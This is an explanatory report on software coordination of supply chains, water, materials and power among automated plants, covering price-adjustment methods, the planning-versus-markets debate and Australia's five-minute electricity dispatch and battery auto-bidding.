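# Machine-to-machine coordination of supply chains, materials, power and water without human planners

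## What has to be coordinated, and what machines already decide

Machine-to-machine coordination is the practice of letting software divide scarce electricity, water, materials and transport among automated plants, utilities and carriers, with no person approving each allocation. Grid operators have used software for decades to tell power stations how much to generate, but software that negotiates contracts in ordinary English dates from the last few years. Some people study the subject to cut costs or prevent shortages, others because they worry that humans could lose control of an economy run this way.

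### Five kinds of decision

Supplying a chip factory takes many separate decisions. Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Company (TSMC) makes chips to other companies' designs. Figures in its *2025 Sustainability Report* imply that it used about 28.8 terawatt-hours of electricity that year, an average of 3.3 gigawatts, or roughly the output of three large nuclear reactors. It also took in 127 million cubic metres of tap water, close to 350,000 a day. Each plant needs power every second, water every day and chemicals every week, and within a year it may need a supplier it has never dealt with.

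These needs run on different clocks, and it helps to give each kind of decision its own name.

| Decision | How often it comes up | At a chip factory |
|---|---|---|
| Physical control | Fractions of a second to minutes | Holding a process at the right temperature; sending a wafer (the silicon disc that becomes chips) to its next machine |
| Dispatch | Every few minutes | Telling each power plant, battery or flexible user how much to produce or consume, so that the factory's supply holds |
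| Ordering | Days to weeks | How much solvent to buy from an existing supplier |
| Contracting | Months to a year or more | Which supplier to use, at what price and on what terms |
| Investment | Years | Whether to build another factory, and where |

### Fixed rules, optimisation programs and AI agents

Three different kinds of software can make such decisions. The simplest would handle the solvent order with a fixed rule, ordering 50 more drums whenever stock falls below 20. It would do this even if demand had doubled or the supplier had just gone bankrupt. Lassiter and Bent (2026) note in *Defining AI Agents* that software that only maps conditions to actions can cope only with situations its designers considered beforehand.

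An optimisation program calculates the order from a mathematical description of the problem. The version tested in *AI Agents for Inventory Control* (Baek, Fu and colleagues, 2026) uses past demand, the expected lead time (the delay between placing an order and receiving the goods), the profit *p* on each unit sold and the cost *h* of keeping an unsold unit for one period. The higher the ratio *p*/(*p* + *h*), the more stock the program orders to avoid running out. If a solvent dealer earns $4 on each drum and pays $1 to keep one in the warehouse, the ratio is 0.8, and the target is enough stock to cover demand about 80% of the time. The formula has no input for news such as a flood at the supplier's plant.

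An AI agent is software that pursues a set goal by taking actions such as bidding, ordering or bargaining. Most current agents are built on a large language model, a program trained on enormous amounts of text. Such a model can read and write ordinary language, work through a problem in steps and operate other software. An agent given the goal of keeping the plant supplied with solvent on a fixed budget could read the flood notice, rerun the optimisation program with a longer lead time, write to other suppliers for quotes and place the order. Definitions vary. Lassiter and Bent quote OpenAI's ("systems that independently accomplish tasks on your behalf") and one from Anthropic that emphasises a model directing its own process and choice of tools.

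*Helicase* (Long, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) recounts that researchers have proposed software agents for supply chains since the early 2000s, but that the work largely stalled in industry. The agents were expensive to write and debug, coordinated badly with one another, and could not handle anything outside the knowledge programmers had given them by hand. Language models ease these problems because they start with broad general knowledge and can communicate in plain text.

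The older methods are still useful. Baek and colleagues ran 1,320 simulated ordering problems and scored each method by a normalised measure of profit. With one of the language models they tested, the optimisation program alone scored 0.445, the AI agent alone scored 0.494, and an agent that could override the program's recommendation scored 0.538. The agent caught things the program missed, such as the seasonality of swimwear sales or a missing shipment. But it also failed to account for goods already in transit, and sometimes mistook random variation for a shift in demand. A sensible system therefore uses both, and much of what people loosely call "AI" in a supply chain is likely to be a combination of rules, optimisation and language models.

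### What "without human planners" means

Here, a human planner is a person who decides or approves who gets which supplies, not someone who only sets goals and limits in advance. In a system without human planners, people may still own the companies, choose what to produce, write the spending limits and keep the power to shut the system down, but they don't decide or approve individual allocations.

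The label "without human planners" fits decisions better than companies. If a firm lets an agent make any purchase under $10,000 and sends the rest to a manager, it has a human planner only for its large purchases.

Feng, McDonald and Zhang (2025), in *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, sort agents by the user's role: operator, collaborator, consultant, approver or, at the highest level of autonomy, observer. On that scale, the human planner disappears between approver and observer. But the "user" can be another AI system, so one agent can approve another's order, and an approval step on an organisation chart does not show that a person was involved. Trumpler, Furlan de Assis and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic AI Autonomy Assessment*, distinguish authority, meaning which decisions an agent may make, from autonomy, meaning how independently it makes them in practice. In their framework, a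 human owns the goal at every level.

Results can depend on whether a person approves each decision or only gives directions. Baek and colleagues tested this in a classroom, where 69 participants managed stock in a simulated business. Participants who saw the agent's recommendation and then made every order themselves scored 0.534. When the agent placed the orders and participants could only offer strategic guidance every four periods, the score was 0.464, no better than the 0.482 the agent reached alone. This was a game, and stronger models have come out since, so the size of the gap may not carry over to a company today. The result is still a reason not to assume that occasional guidance works as well as approving each decision.

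### How far machines decide alone in 2026

Machines make nearly all physical control decisions. In its annual report for 2025, TSMC describes a process-control system that detects and diagnoses deviations, an automated handling system that carries wafers between areas of a factory, and a scheduling engine that uses AI to assign work to machines. People design and maintain these systems, but they could not approve each movement of a wafer.

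Dispatch is nearly as automatic. On large grids a program computes the instructions while control room staff watch and can intervene. In some markets the program's inputs include offers from auto-bidders, software that sets a company's bids with little or no human help. In a neighbourhood field study that Wörner and colleagues published in 2022, participants set limits on the prices they would accept, an auction program matched local green electricity with local demand, and an algorithm at the utility bought or sold the difference. Nobody approved individual trades, but the participants' price limits left many offers unmatched. Sellers would not go below the price the utility already paid for their power, and buyers who had said they would pay extra for green electricity never bid extra for it.

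Ordering is only partly automated. Baek and colleagues write that a program usually recommends a quantity and a person makes the final decision. Gieger and Metzger (2026), in *How using autonomous AI in supply chains can build economic resilience*, agree that most supply chains still depend on people to pass decisions from one system to the next. Metzger works for SAP, which sells software for this purpose and has an incentive to overstate how far automation has come, so the admission deserves some weight. Most uses of language models in the field remain narrow, such as forecasting demand for one company. Long, Simchi-Levi and colleagues (2026), in *Reliability and Effectiveness of Autonomous AI Agents in Supply Chain Management*, let AI agents make every ordering decision in a four-company chain, but only in a simulation.

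Agents have begun to make contracts, mostly small ones. *AWS Marketplace lets AI agents buy software autonomously* (Shao, 2026) reports that Amazon's cloud business now lets corporate customers give an agent a budget, a list of permitted purchases and rules for when to ask a person. Within those limits, the agent can choose a product, check the terms and pay. An executive at Vanta, a compliance company, told Shao that he expects small, frequent purchases to become fully autonomous, but that for deals of seven figures and up "you're always going to have a human in the loop". Software arrives instantly and often comes with a free trial, so a software purchase is easier to undo than a chemical contract. Closer to physical supply, *Procurement Teams Use AI to Reach Deals Humans Can’t* (PYMNTS, 2026) describes agents that negotiate terms with suppliers and close deals, and Trumpler and colleagues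 mention Walmart as a company that automates many of its smaller supplier negotiations.

People still make the investment decisions. In January 2026 TSMC's chairman, C.C. Wei, told investors that the company would open its second Arizona factory earlier than planned (Focus Taiwan, *TSMC runs record profit in 2025*, 2026). The factory is part of a $165 billion programme in the United States. Manufacturing Dive quotes Wei as saying that TSMC builds abroad because customers want some geographic flexibility, and that governments have to offer enough support. Software can forecast demand for such a decision, but judging a government's promises is harder to automate, and the company cannot start over if it builds in the wrong place.

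Machines decide less on their own as the timescale gets longer. This is partly because slow decisions are expensive and hard to reverse, whereas many fast ones are individually trivial. But machines also make fast decisions with serious consequences, such as power dispatch, where a mistake can black out a region, because people are too slow to make them.

### How power, water and materials differ

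On an electric grid, production and consumption must match at every instant. If they don't, the frequency of the alternating current drifts from its set value, and beyond a certain point equipment disconnects to protect itself. Batteries and pumped-storage reservoirs can absorb part of a mismatch, but most grids have little storage relative to their consumption. This leaves no time for negotiation once a shortage has begun, so automatic controls have to respond within seconds and dispatch within minutes. Electricity is easy to move, however. A factory can draw on a power station hundreds of kilometres away if the lines between them have spare capacity.

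A reservoir can hold months of supply, but moving water is slow and expensive because a cubic metre weighs a tonne. TSMC's daily intake would fill more than 17,000 tanker trucks of 20 tonnes each. The company has prepared water trucks for droughts, as the Taipei Times (2021) reported. They can keep critical processes going for a while, but they can't carry enough to replace a river. Without a pipeline between basins (a basin is the area that drains into one river), a surplus in one is of little use to the next. TSMC also recycles water, and its systems recovered 319 million cubic metres in 2025, two and a half times the amount it drew from the tap.

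Some of the reclaimed water available to TSMC was too far from its factories to deliver, so in September 2025 the company started an exchange with industrial users near a reclamation plant in Tainan. The city's water bureau coordinates the exchange, which is modeled on carbon trading. In effect, the participants trade claims on water without moving the water far from the plant.

Materials can be stored and shipped almost anywhere, so a company can protect itself against disruptions with a buffer of stock or spare capacity. Coordination is still difficult because of lead times and because one supplier's product may not be able to replace another's. TSMC requires makers of raw wafers to pass strict quality certification and audits them periodically. It buys from several at once to limit the risk, and most of its chemical suppliers have put their new operations near its main factories. If an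 agent finds a cheaper chemical on the other side of the world, the chemical still needs testing, which may take far longer than the search.

The three supplies are also complementary inputs, meaning that a plant needs all of them at once. A chip factory with full water tanks and full warehouses produces nothing during a power cut. Coordinating each supply well on its own is not enough if the plant still ends up without one of them.

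### Central plans, prices and bargaining

Suppose two plants each want 80 tonnes of a solvent and the producer has only 100.

Under a central plan, one authority or program collects information about both plants and assigns the quantities. It might give 70 tonnes to the plant that would lose more by stopping and 30 to the other. This can produce the best possible division if the plants report their needs truthfully and accept the result.

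With prices, the producer raises the price until the two requests add up to 100. Each plant works out how much it wants at that price, and nobody else has to know its costs. But a hospital laundry and a maker of luxury handbags may bid the same, so what a plant can pay is not always a good measure of what matters.

In bilateral bargaining, two parties settle terms between themselves. A plant with a contract for 80 tonnes might give up 20 in return for cash and priority on next month's delivery. Bargaining can cover purity, delivery dates, penalties and other terms that can't be reduced to a single number. But each pair sees only its own deal, so separate pairs may make sensible deals that assign the same truck to two customers.

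Real systems mix these methods. A scheduling engine plans work centrally inside a TSMC factory, while the company negotiates with its outside suppliers. In many electricity markets, companies submit price offers to one central program and can also sign private long-term contracts. The Tainan water exchange combines a public coordinator, a bargain among users and a transferable claim, so it is hard to classify as any one method.

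## Using prices to divide scarce supplies among automated plants

Suppose two automated plants, A and B, draw on a reservoir that can supply 100 units of water a day. Each plant puts its water to the most valuable uses first, so each additional unit is worth less than the last. When plant A already has *x* units, one more is worth 20 − 0.2*x* dollars to it (its marginal value). When plant B has *y* units, one more is worth 16 − 0.2*y* dollars. If water were free, A would take 100 units a day and B would take 80, for a total of 80 more than the reservoir can supply.

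The best division maximizes the total value to both plants while keeping *x* + *y* at or below 100. At that division, the last unit is worth the same in either plant, since otherwise moving a unit from one to the other would raise the total. Setting 20 − 0.2*x* equal to 16 − 0.2*y*, with *x* + *y* = 100, gives 60 units for A and 40 for B. The total value is $1,320, compared with $1,300 for an equal split.

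At that division, the last unit is worth $8 in either plant. This is the shadow price of the water, the value of one more unit of a scarce supply. With 101 units in the reservoir, the total would rise by about $8, so a small extra flow is worth buying at $5 a unit but not at $10. With 200 units, there would be enough for both plants, and the shadow price would be zero.

If the reservoir charges $8 per unit, each plant can decide how much to buy without knowing anything about the other. Plant A buys until its marginal value falls to $8, at 60 units, and Plant B does the same, stopping at 40.

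This works only if the plants treat the price as given, which is a big assumption when there are only two. Suppose A's software calculates that its own orders push the price up, so it asks for only 40 units. The price must then fall to $4 for B to take the other 60. A's gain after paying for its water rises from $360 to $480, but the total value falls to $1,240. With hundreds of plants, none would gain much by ordering less to lower the price.

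### Finding the price by trial and error

Nobody knows in advance that the right price is $8. An obvious way to find it is to raise the price when plants order too much and lower it when they order too little:

new price = old price + *s* × excess demand

Excess demand is total orders minus supply, and *s* sets how strongly the price reacts to it. Léon Walras proposed this kind of process in 1874, and economists call it tâtonnement, French for "groping" (Goktas, Chura and colleagues, *Tractable General Equilibrium*, 2025).

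At a price *p*, A orders 100 − 5*p* units and B orders 80 − 5*p*, so excess demand is 80 − 10*p*. Under the rule, each round therefore multiplies the price's distance from $8 by (1 − 10*s*). With *s* = 0.05, the distance halves every round. With *s* = 0.25, the multiplier is −1.5, so the price overshoots $8 by more each round.

| Round | Price with *s* = 0.05 | Price with *s* = 0.25 |
|---|---|---|
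| Start | $7.00 | $7.00 |
| 1 | $7.50 | $9.50 |
| 2 | $7.75 | $5.75 |
| 3 | $7.88 | $11.38 |
| 4 | $7.94 | $2.94 |
| 5 | $7.97 | $15.59 |

In the right-hand column, the price then drops to zero, and the plants order 180 units in total. This demand raises the price to $20, at which they order nothing, and the price keeps alternating between zero and $20.

Any *s* between 0 and 0.2 is safe here, but the limit depends on the plants. The 10 in the multiplier is the number of units by which total orders fall when the price rises by a dollar. If a third plant joins that responds as strongly as A and B each do, the 10 becomes 15. With *s* = 0.15, the error then grows by a quarter each round instead of halving. So a price rule that a utility tuned for a few customers who responded weakly to prices could become unstable after more customers install software that reacts to prices.

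The swings do more damage if the plants draw water at every trial price, because they run short in one round and leave water unused in the next. If the plants only state what they would buy at each trial price, and the reservoir releases water once the price has settled, a bad value of *s* only wastes some computing time.

### Splitting a large problem into small ones

The same idea lets a computer break a huge allocation problem into pieces, a technique known as dual decomposition. Write *V*<sub>A</sub>(*x*) and *V*<sub>B</sub>(*y*) for the total value each plant gets from its water. Instead of forbidding the plants to use more than 100 units, charge *p* for each unit above 100 and pay *p* for each unit below:

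*V*<sub>A</sub>(*x*) + *V*<sub>B</sub>(*y*) − *p*(*x* + *y* − 100) = [*V*<sub>A</sub>(*x*) − *px*] + [*V*<sub>B</sub>(*y*) − *py*] + 100*p*

The first bracket involves only plant A and the second only plant B, so each plant can maximise its own bracket separately. Adding up their best results gives a ceiling on what any division of the water could achieve. The ceiling is $1,340 at a price of $6 and is lowest at $8, where it equals the best achievable total of $1,320. The trial-and-error rule moves the price toward that lowest point, because the slope of the ceiling at any price is the excess demand with its sign reversed. With thousands of plants and several supplies, the method needs one price for each supply, and the plants can calculate at the same time.

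The right price does not always determine how much each plant will order. Suppose 100 units of water are available, and each unit is worth a flat $10 to plant A and $8 to plant B, up to 80 units each. A should get 80 units and B the remaining 20, at a shadow price of $8. B would order 80 units at $7.99 and none at $8.01, but at exactly $8 it gains nothing from any amount, so it has no reason to order 20 in particular.

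Dantzig-Wolfe decomposition, which George Dantzig and Philip Wolfe published in 1960, handles such cases by having the centre assign quantities as well as set prices. The centre sends out prices, and each plant replies with its best complete plan at those prices. The centre keeps every plan it receives and calculates the best weighted mix that fits the supply. That calculation also produces the prices for the next round, and the process stops when no plant can offer a plan that would improve the mix. Here B would have offered "take 80" and "take nothing", and the centre would combine a quarter of the first with three quarters of the second to get 20 units. The plants still don't have to share their technical details.

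### When no price works, or prices never settle

All of this assumes that plants adjust smoothly, but real ones often have start-up costs or can't run at half capacity. Suppose plants A and B each earn $10 a unit on up to 80 units of water, but each costs $300 to start. With 100 units available, the best plan is to run one plant at 80, which leaves $500 after the start-up cost. The remaining 20 units would earn the other plant only $200, so it should stay off. No price produces this plan, because below $6.25 a unit both plants start and order 160 units in total, and above it neither starts. A person or program has to choose which plant runs. Electricity markets have the same problem because many power stations are expensive to start.

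Adjusting prices by trial and error can fail even when every good is divisible. Scarf (1960), in *Some Examples of Global Instability of the Competitive Equilibrium*, constructed small economies in which some prices would balance supply and demand, but trial and error never reaches them. In his best-known example, three traders each own one good and need two goods in fixed proportions. Applied to this report's supplies, a power company needs equal amounts of electricity and water, a water company needs water and chemicals, and a chemical company needs chemicals and electricity. Each company has one unit of its own product and sells it to pay for what it needs. Supply and demand balance when all three prices are equal.

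Now suppose electricity costs 2 and the others cost 1. The power company is richer than before and can afford two thirds of a unit each of electricity and water. The chemical company has to buy the expensive electricity, so it can afford only a third of a unit of each of its inputs. The water company still gets half a unit of each. Orders for electricity add up to exactly one unit, which matches the supply, so its price does not fall. Water is short by a sixth of a unit and chemicals are in surplus by a sixth, so the price of water rises and the price of chemicals falls. The high price moves from electricity to water, then to chemicals, then back to electricity. Scarf showed that prices oscillate without tending towards equilibrium unless they start at the balanced ones. If they change in discrete rounds, as they would in software, they spiral outwards.

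Prices can circle instead of settling when people trade. *Global instability in experimental general equilibrium* (2004) describes a laboratory test with a double auction, in which buyers and sellers both post offers. Average prices converged in the versions of the economy where the theory predicted convergence, and circled in the predicted direction where it predicted circling.

Economists have known since the late 1950s that prices settle under the price rule if goods are gross substitutes, meaning that a higher price for one good never reduces demand for another. A factory's power, water and materials are complementary inputs, which is close to the opposite case. But complementarity alone isn't enough to cause Scarf's cycles. His traders earn their income by selling to one another, so every price change also alters what they can afford. A plant that has plenty of cash and spends little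 of its budget on water is closer to the first example, where small enough price steps work. Scarf's example is closer to a closed group of companies that earn nearly all their income from each other.

Goktas and colleagues found a pricing process that avoids the cycle. Roughly, it announces trial prices, observes the excess demand at those prices, and uses that excess demand to adjust the original prices. This look-ahead step makes prices converge in Scarf's economy, and each price still depends only on demand for its own good. The process also worked in simulations with up to 1,000 consumers and 1,000 goods, although the researchers first had to search for a suitable step size. In a real market, participants would have to be willing to report what they would buy or sell at the trial prices before anyone trades.

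*Settling the Complexity of Arrow-Debreu Equilibria in Markets with Additively Separable Utilities* (2009) explains that finding market-clearing prices is PPAD-hard when goods go together in fixed proportions. PPAD is a class of problems whose solutions are guaranteed to exist but for which no fast general method is known. Accepting approximate prices doesn't always help. *Constant Inapproximability for Fisher Markets* (2026) proves that one kind of exchange market stays hard for any error below 1/11.

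These results concern the worst case, and Goktas and colleagues quickly solved large markets of a PPAD-hard type. The results also apply to full economies in which incomes depend on prices. Dividing supplies to maximise a stated total is much easier, provided no plants are indivisible. Kantorovich (1975) reported in his Nobel lecture, *Mathematics in Economics*, that computers rapidly solved such problems with tens or hundreds of thousands of variables. The hardness results don't favour markets over planners, because a market that reliably found the prices quickly would itself be a fast way to compute them.

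### Could a planner replace the market?

If a computer can calculate the $8, why does anyone need to trade? Economists have argued about this for a century in the socialist calculation debate.

Mises (1920) argued in *Economic Calculation in the Socialist Commonwealth* that a state which owned all the factories and raw materials could not use them rationally. Nobody would buy or sell them, so they would have no money prices, and without prices the state could not compare the costs of different ways of making things.

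Oskar Lange replied in the 1930s that a planning board could set the prices itself. Managers would minimise costs and produce until the cost of one more unit equalled its price, while the board would follow the trial-and-error rule, raising the price of anything in shortage and lowering the price of anything in surplus. Friedrich Hayek objected that the board would need an army of controllers to check the managers' figures, and that nothing would stop the managers from cheating, as Jacek Kochanowicz recounts in his introduction to the 1990 edition of Mises.

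In 1939 Leonid Kantorovich showed how to calculate the best production plan under resource limits, and the calculation also produced a number for each resource that measured its scarcity. These shadow prices, which he called resolving multipliers, required no buying or selling. That refutes the strongest reading of Mises, on which such numbers can't exist without exchange. But the calculation needs inputs. In the water example these are the plants' marginal values, which a real plant knows largely because its products sell for a price. The Austrian school, which follows Mises, still holds that without private ownership of the means of production, nobody can determine whether a project's benefits exceed its costs, either beforehand or afterwards. Truitt and Busk (2026) set out this view in *The Calculation Debate in a New Century*.

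In *The Use of Knowledge in Society* (1945), Hayek moved the argument from calculation to knowledge. He pointed out that the facts a planner needs are scattered among people who each know a little, such as the shipper who has heard of a half-empty steamer or the manager who knows of an idle machine. Much of this knowledge changes daily and is lost in statistics, which lump together things that differ in place and quality. Prices let people adjust to such facts without knowing them. If a source of tin fails, the price of tin rises, and thousands of users economise without knowing why. Hayek accepted that even a single mind with all the facts would need something like shadow prices, but he objected that no single mind ever has all the facts.

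In *The Computer and the Market* (1967), Lange wrote that a computer could now solve the equations in less than a second, "so what's the trouble?" He described the market as a slow computing device from before the electronic age, whose adjustments might oscillate or never converge. He had a point about the oscillations, since a computer can work through them internally without cutting off anyone's water. He also conceded that some economic processes were too complex for any computer. Faster computers address the objection about calculation, but not Hayek's objection.

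Kantorovich, who defended planning and had worked on it for decades, told his Nobel audience that the necessary data often contained considerable errors or did not exist, because nobody had needed them before. Local managers were judged by actual prices, not by his theoretical ones, and it was hard to give people a personal reason to supply correct information. He thought an economy could not be centralised "up to the last nail", and praised Dantzig and Wolfe's method as a brilliant way of leaving decisions at lower levels.

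### Does AI weaken Hayek's argument?

Brynjolfsson and Hitzig (2025), in *AI's Use of Knowledge in Society*, argue that AI weakens the case for local decisions by turning knowledge that people once carried in their heads into data that can be shared, and by letting one decision-maker process far more of it.

Their model has a headquarters and a number of local managers, and asks who should own the assets. It uses two main quantities. The coordination multiplier λ is the factor by which a manager's effort becomes more productive when headquarters directs everything jointly, and α is the share of that effort's value a manager could realise alone. With *N* managers, of whom headquarters can keep track of *K*, central ownership is certain to be better if

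λ > (*N*/*K*) × (1 + α(*N* + 1)/(*N* − 1))

With 100 sites and α = 0.2, if headquarters can follow only 50 sites, the formula guarantees that centralising is better only when joint direction makes effort at least about 2.4 times as productive. If AI lets headquarters follow all 100, a factor of 1.2 is enough. This holds only if local knowledge can be transferred. Otherwise, local ownership is better in the model, as Hayek would have expected.

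Their evidence is mostly about retailing. From 1987 Walmart linked its stores to headquarters by satellite, and central managers used the sales data to decide what each shop would stock. The four largest firms' share of American retail rose from under 15% in the 1970s to over 40% today. This evidence shows that information technology can centralise decisions inside a company, but most of it predates modern AI, and Walmart still negotiates with its manufacturers.

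Goldfarb's published reply, *Artificial intelligence and decentralization*, argues that AI could also move knowledge from headquarters to local operators. Headquarters has hard-to-transfer knowledge too, about marketing and supply chains for example, and a local restaurant owner who could get it from AI would no longer need a franchise. Goldfarb also expects the technology to spread widely, and questions whether a model of one firm supports conclusions about Hayek and command economies. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig partly anticipate the first point, but think centralisation still works better where operations depend heavily on one another. Plants that share a reservoir or a power line often depend on one another in this way.

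Other critics argue that AI can't replace markets, however much data it processes. Boettke and Giguère (2026), in *Markets and Machines*, argue that prices result from competition, and that the knowledge in them doesn't exist without bargaining. *The Algorithmic Calculation Problem*, a 2026 preprint, argues more specifically that AI models lack information about what other bidders would have paid for the same resources, which only competitive bidding reveals. The Cosmos Institute's *AI won't fix central planning* gives the example of the Walkman. Sony launched it in 1979 although its own surveys had found no demand for a tape player that couldn't record, and more data of that kind would not have helped.

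The Cosmos essay also argues that some knowledge can't be turned into data at all, such as a bank manager's sense that a borrower is hiding something. This argument is less convincing. The essay itself notes that the philosopher Michael Polanyi once used driving as an example of a skill that theory could not replace, and that cars now drive themselves. It responds that driving is a narrower task than reading people, which is true, but driving still shows that a skill once thought irreplaceable by theory can be automated.

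How much these objections matter depends on the decision. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig's argument is strongest for dividing next week's supply among existing plants, which takes little entrepreneurial imagination and relies on figures already in a database, such as a reservoir level or the solvent left in a tank. The Walkman argument applies to deciding what to build next, which people still do. AI does not remove the motive to misreport. Plant A gained $120 by asking for too little water, and a more capable agent would find that strategy sooner. When one company owns all the plants, it can read their sensors and redirect the water, but separate owners have reason to keep their figures private or misstate them.

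Direct tests of planners against markets are rare. *Testing Centralized and Polycentric Computational Planning* (Fernández Salguero, 2026) simulated economies of 150 sectors and gave each system a combined loss score covering shortages, inequality, corruption and other faults. The average loss was 0.10 for the planner and 0.31 for the market. But the planner had data on which industries supplied which, while the market's firms neither used that information nor had to buy their inputs. In a typical run, about 41% of sectors had no firms. Fernández Salguero acknowledges these flaws and concludes that the experiment does not show that planning is better.

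## Electricity: markets that computers bid into and clear every few minutes

Machines already allocate electricity with less human help than any other supply. In Australia's National Electricity Market, which covers the east and south of the country, a program sets prices and sends instructions to power stations, batteries and some large users every five minutes. *A price mechanism survey of the Australian National Electricity Market* (Katona, Nikitopoulos and Schlögl, 2023) notes that there is no day-ahead market, so the system relies mostly on this calculation to match supply with demand.

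### One dispatch interval

Companies send their bids to the Australian Energy Market Operator (AEMO). Each bid spreads a plant's capacity over ten price bands, for example 100 megawatts (MW) at $30 per megawatt-hour and another 50 MW at $90. Companies cannot change the band prices after 12:30 pm the day before, but they can move capacity between bands, which traders call rebidding, until just before the interval begins. They can rebid as often as they like, but only the last version before the deadline enters the calculation (Australian Energy Regulator [AER], 2026).

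At the deadline, AEMO takes a snapshot of the bids, the output of every plant and the state of the network. Separate software, some of it using machine learning, forecasts demand at the end of the interval. The snapshot and forecast go into a linear program, a standard kind of optimisation in which every relationship is a weighted sum. AEMO's *Dispatch information* gives the program's aim as maximising the value of trade. When demand is fixed, this means meeting it at the lowest cost, based on the bids.

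The program has to stay within the network's limits. Engineers write each limit as an inequality, as WattClarity's *Constraint Equations, and Constraint Sets* explains. The left side adds up quantities the program can change, such as the output of two power stations that share a line, and the right side is a number it can't change, such as the line's capacity.

The solution contains a price for each of five regions and a target for each plant. It covers energy and ten frequency services, in which plants are paid to stand ready to raise or lower output when the grid's frequency drifts. The program solves for all eleven together because the same megawatt of battery capacity can't be committed twice. AEMO sends the targets electronically, directly to the plant's controls where possible, according to its *Dispatch procedure* (2024). WattClarity's *the Dispatch Interval in the Real World* (2025)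 puts the whole sequence at about 35 seconds. Companies receive their targets about 20 seconds into the interval they apply to.

Sometimes no solution satisfies every limit. The program then breaks the limits with the smallest penalties. People set these penalties beforehand, as multiples of the market's maximum price, and so decided which limits the program would break first.

Start-up costs, which simple pricing could not handle in the water example, need separate treatment here too. The program runs more than once per interval, partly to decide which fast-starting plants to switch on. Owners of slower plants decide for themselves when to start them.

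### Why the price depends on the place

Suppose a town with a chip factory uses 300 MW. Generators at the far end of a transmission line can supply any amount at $20 per megawatt-hour, but the line carries only 200 MW. A local power station charges $60. If *x* is the far generators' output and *y* the local station's, the program has to minimise

20*x* + 60*y*, with *x* + *y* = 300 and *x* ≤ 200

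It fills the line and takes the remaining 100 MW locally, at a total cost of $10,000 an hour.

The price in each place is the cost of supplying one more megawatt there. In town the price is $60, because the line is full and the extra megawatt has to come from the local station. At the far end the price is $20, because the cheap generators can supply the extra megawatt without using the line. The line also has a shadow price. If it could carry 201 MW, one megawatt of $20 power would replace one of $60 power, and the total cost would fall by $40 an hour.

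| | Quantity | Price per MWh | Dollars per hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Town pays | 300 MW | $60 | 18,000 |
| Far generators receive | 200 MW | $20 | 4,000 |
| Local station receives | 100 MW | $60 | 6,000 |
| Left over | | | 8,000 |

The $8,000 is the congestion revenue, equal to the 200 MW on the line times the $40 price difference. If the line could carry 300 MW, this revenue would disappear, and the town would pay $6,000 instead of $18,000. Whoever keeps the congestion revenue therefore has a reason not to expand the line.

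In Australia, AEMO auctions the rights to this money every quarter, according to the AER's *Wholesale electricity market performance report 2026* (2026). The rights are useful to a company that generates at the cheap end and has promised power to customers at the expensive end, because they pay out when the price gap costs it money. But a company that holds them and owns a power station at the expensive end has less reason to run it, since extra output there might close the gap.

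Real prices also include the cost of energy lost in transmission. PJM's *LMP Supports Competitive Wholesale Power Markets* (2024) divides them into energy, congestion and losses. PJM, which runs the grid in all or part of 13 American states, calculates prices at points across its high-voltage network, whereas Australia has one price for each region. Regional prices are simpler, but they may not show that a line inside a region is full. The AER reports that congestion costs are rising, and says that without price signals new power stations aren't always built where they would keep costs down.

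All of these calculations rely on bids, which may not match the plants' true costs. The town needs 100 MW from the local station whatever the station charges, so if the station's owner bid $300, the program would set a price of $300.

### How an auto-bidder runs a battery

A gas-fired station can run as long as it has fuel, so its owner mostly needs to know what the fuel costs. A battery holds only a small amount of energy, so its owner has to decide when to use it, and the best time changes with each new forecast.

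For example, a battery might hold 100 megawatt-hours at 5 pm, enough for one hour at its full power of 100 MW. Its software forecasts a price of $150 per megawatt-hour from 6 to 7 pm and $400 from 7 to 8 pm. Energy sold at 6 pm can't be sold at 7 pm, so each stored megawatt-hour is worth $400, its shadow price. The auto-bidder therefore puts the battery's capacity for 6 pm in a price band at or above $400.

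At 5:40 a new weather forecast predicts more wind, and the expected price for 7 pm falls to $120, making 6 pm the better hour to sell. The auto-bidder moves the 100 MW for 6 pm into a price band near zero, so the program will almost certainly dispatch the battery then. The owner still earns the market price. The auto-bidder must also set the battery's stated availability for 7 pm to zero, because it will be empty by then.

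Charging works the same way in reverse. A battery that loses 15% of the energy it takes in has to sell power bought at $40 for more than about $47 to make a profit, before counting wear.

Fluence (2026), which sells one of the most widely used auto-bidders in Australia, told the Australian Energy Regulator that its software reads signals from the battery, forecasts prices with machine learning and plans when to charge and discharge within explicit limits. Every five minutes, if the plan has changed, the software sends the market operator, AEMO, new availabilities for every interval left in the schedule. The forecasting is AI in the ordinary sense, but an optimisation program produces the bids, and Fluence describes nothing like a language model bargaining over terms.

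Modo Energy's *Rebidding in the NEM* (2025) found that batteries which rebid more often did not capture more of the available revenue. Accurate forecasts mattered more, and batteries using the same auto-bidder sometimes had very different results.

### How far auto-bidders have spread

The AER's *Automated bidding and utilisation of third-party services* (August 2026) attributes "the vast majority of rebids made by renewable and battery resources" to auto-bidding but gives no figure. The regulator's performance report, published two weeks later, has detailed counts of bids by technology but doesn't separate bids made by people from those made by programs.

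| | 2020 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Initial offers | 1.5 million | 6.5 million |
| Rebids | 5.4 million | 73 million |
| of which by batteries | 2.6 million | 49 million |
| Registered generating units at year end | 295 | 420 |

These counts are consistent with the claim but can't prove it. The average unit submitted about 189,000 bids in 2025, or more than 500 a day, too many for any trading desk to enter by hand. Batteries, wind, solar and other newer technologies made 72 million of the 79 million initial offers and rebids. If auto-bidders make the vast majority of rebids for these plants, they make most of the rebids in the market. The AER attributes the rise to automated bidding, especially by batteries, and finds that new plants and new markets explain only a small part of it.

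But the 73 million rebids represent far fewer decisions about who gets electricity. About 68 million of the year's bids were for frequency services, compared with 12 million for energy. Many were overwritten within the same five minutes. SEC Energy, a state-owned company in Victoria that owns batteries, says in its *Submission to the Rebidding and Technical Parameters Guideline Review Consultation Paper* (2026) that a significant share of rebids make no material difference to price or volume.

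Batteries are starting to replace gas and hydro plants in setting the evening peak price. Evening prices fell in 2025, and the AER attributes part of the fall to new batteries. The speed and number of these batteries would have had some effect under any bidding method, so it's hard to say how much auto-bidding contributed.

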